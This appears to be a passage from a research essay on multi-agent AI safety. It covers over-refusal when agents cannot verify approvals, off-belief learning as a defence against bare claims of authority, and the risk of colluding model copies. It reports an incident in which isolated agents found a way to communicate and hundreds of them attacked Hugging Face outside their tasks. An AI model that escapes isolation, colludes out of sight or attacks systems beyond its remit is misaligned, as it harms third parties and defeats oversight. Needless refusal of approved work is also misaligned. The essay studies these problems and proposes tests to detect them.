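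This reply reduces over-refusal without removing it. When nobody can confirm an approval, the agent will delay true ones along with false ones. Training may also teach the agent caution without teaching it when caution is needed, as Nemotron's drop on true claims suggests could happen. But some over-refusal is simply error, since WaltzRL lowered both harmful answers and needless refusals. A useful test would count both the approved requests that the agent refuses and the unapproved ones that it accepts. It would record a request for proof as a separate outcome, as Zhu and colleagues do with steps such as seeking verification.

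### Off-belief learning and claims of authority

Among the coordination methods, off-belief learning comes closest to what is needed for safety when a partner makes claims. Fictitious co-play trains an agent to detect its partner's habits and follow them. An off-belief agent instead treats its partner's past moves as random, so it reads no hidden agreement into them and gives a bare claim of approval no weight. The claim's likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, the same as for a liar who copies honest wording, so the agent reaches the same cautious conclusion without having to assume its partner is lying.

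A signature that the tool has verified still counts as evidence because a random sender would almost never produce a valid one. A Hanabi hint keeps its literal content in much the same way. In principle, an off-belief agent would leave the records alone when it had only a partner's word and delete them once it had a valid signature from the right person.

However, off-belief learning only addresses what an agent should believe. The reward still determines which actions count as harmful, so an off-belief agent rewarded for every deletion will delete. A hostile partner could exploit the agent's assumption that partners will act sensibly from now on, and a stolen signature would deceive it as easily as any other agent. Applying the method to the whole conversation would also discard the ordinary shared understanding that lets strangers work together. A narrower version is worth borrowing, in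 which an agent gives no weight to a bare claim of authority but interprets the rest of its partner's messages normally. This version is only a proposal so far.

### When copies coordinate too well

Better coordination among copies of one model is a hazard. Copies share habits, so an argument that persuades one to leave its task is likely to persuade the others, and they may all understand signals that a human reading the log would not. Training that helps copies cooperate on legitimate tasks could help them just as much on illegitimate ones.

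METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, which was outside their assigned tasks. Because the agents could communicate and came from more than one model, the incident is not evidence that copies of a model can coordinate without contact.

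Developers can test for that separately by giving copies of a model different tasks and no way to communicate, then offering a reward that the copies can earn only if several of them break the same rule. If training for coordination raises the score on this test, it has made the model less safe, even if the model's scores on ordinary teamwork improve.
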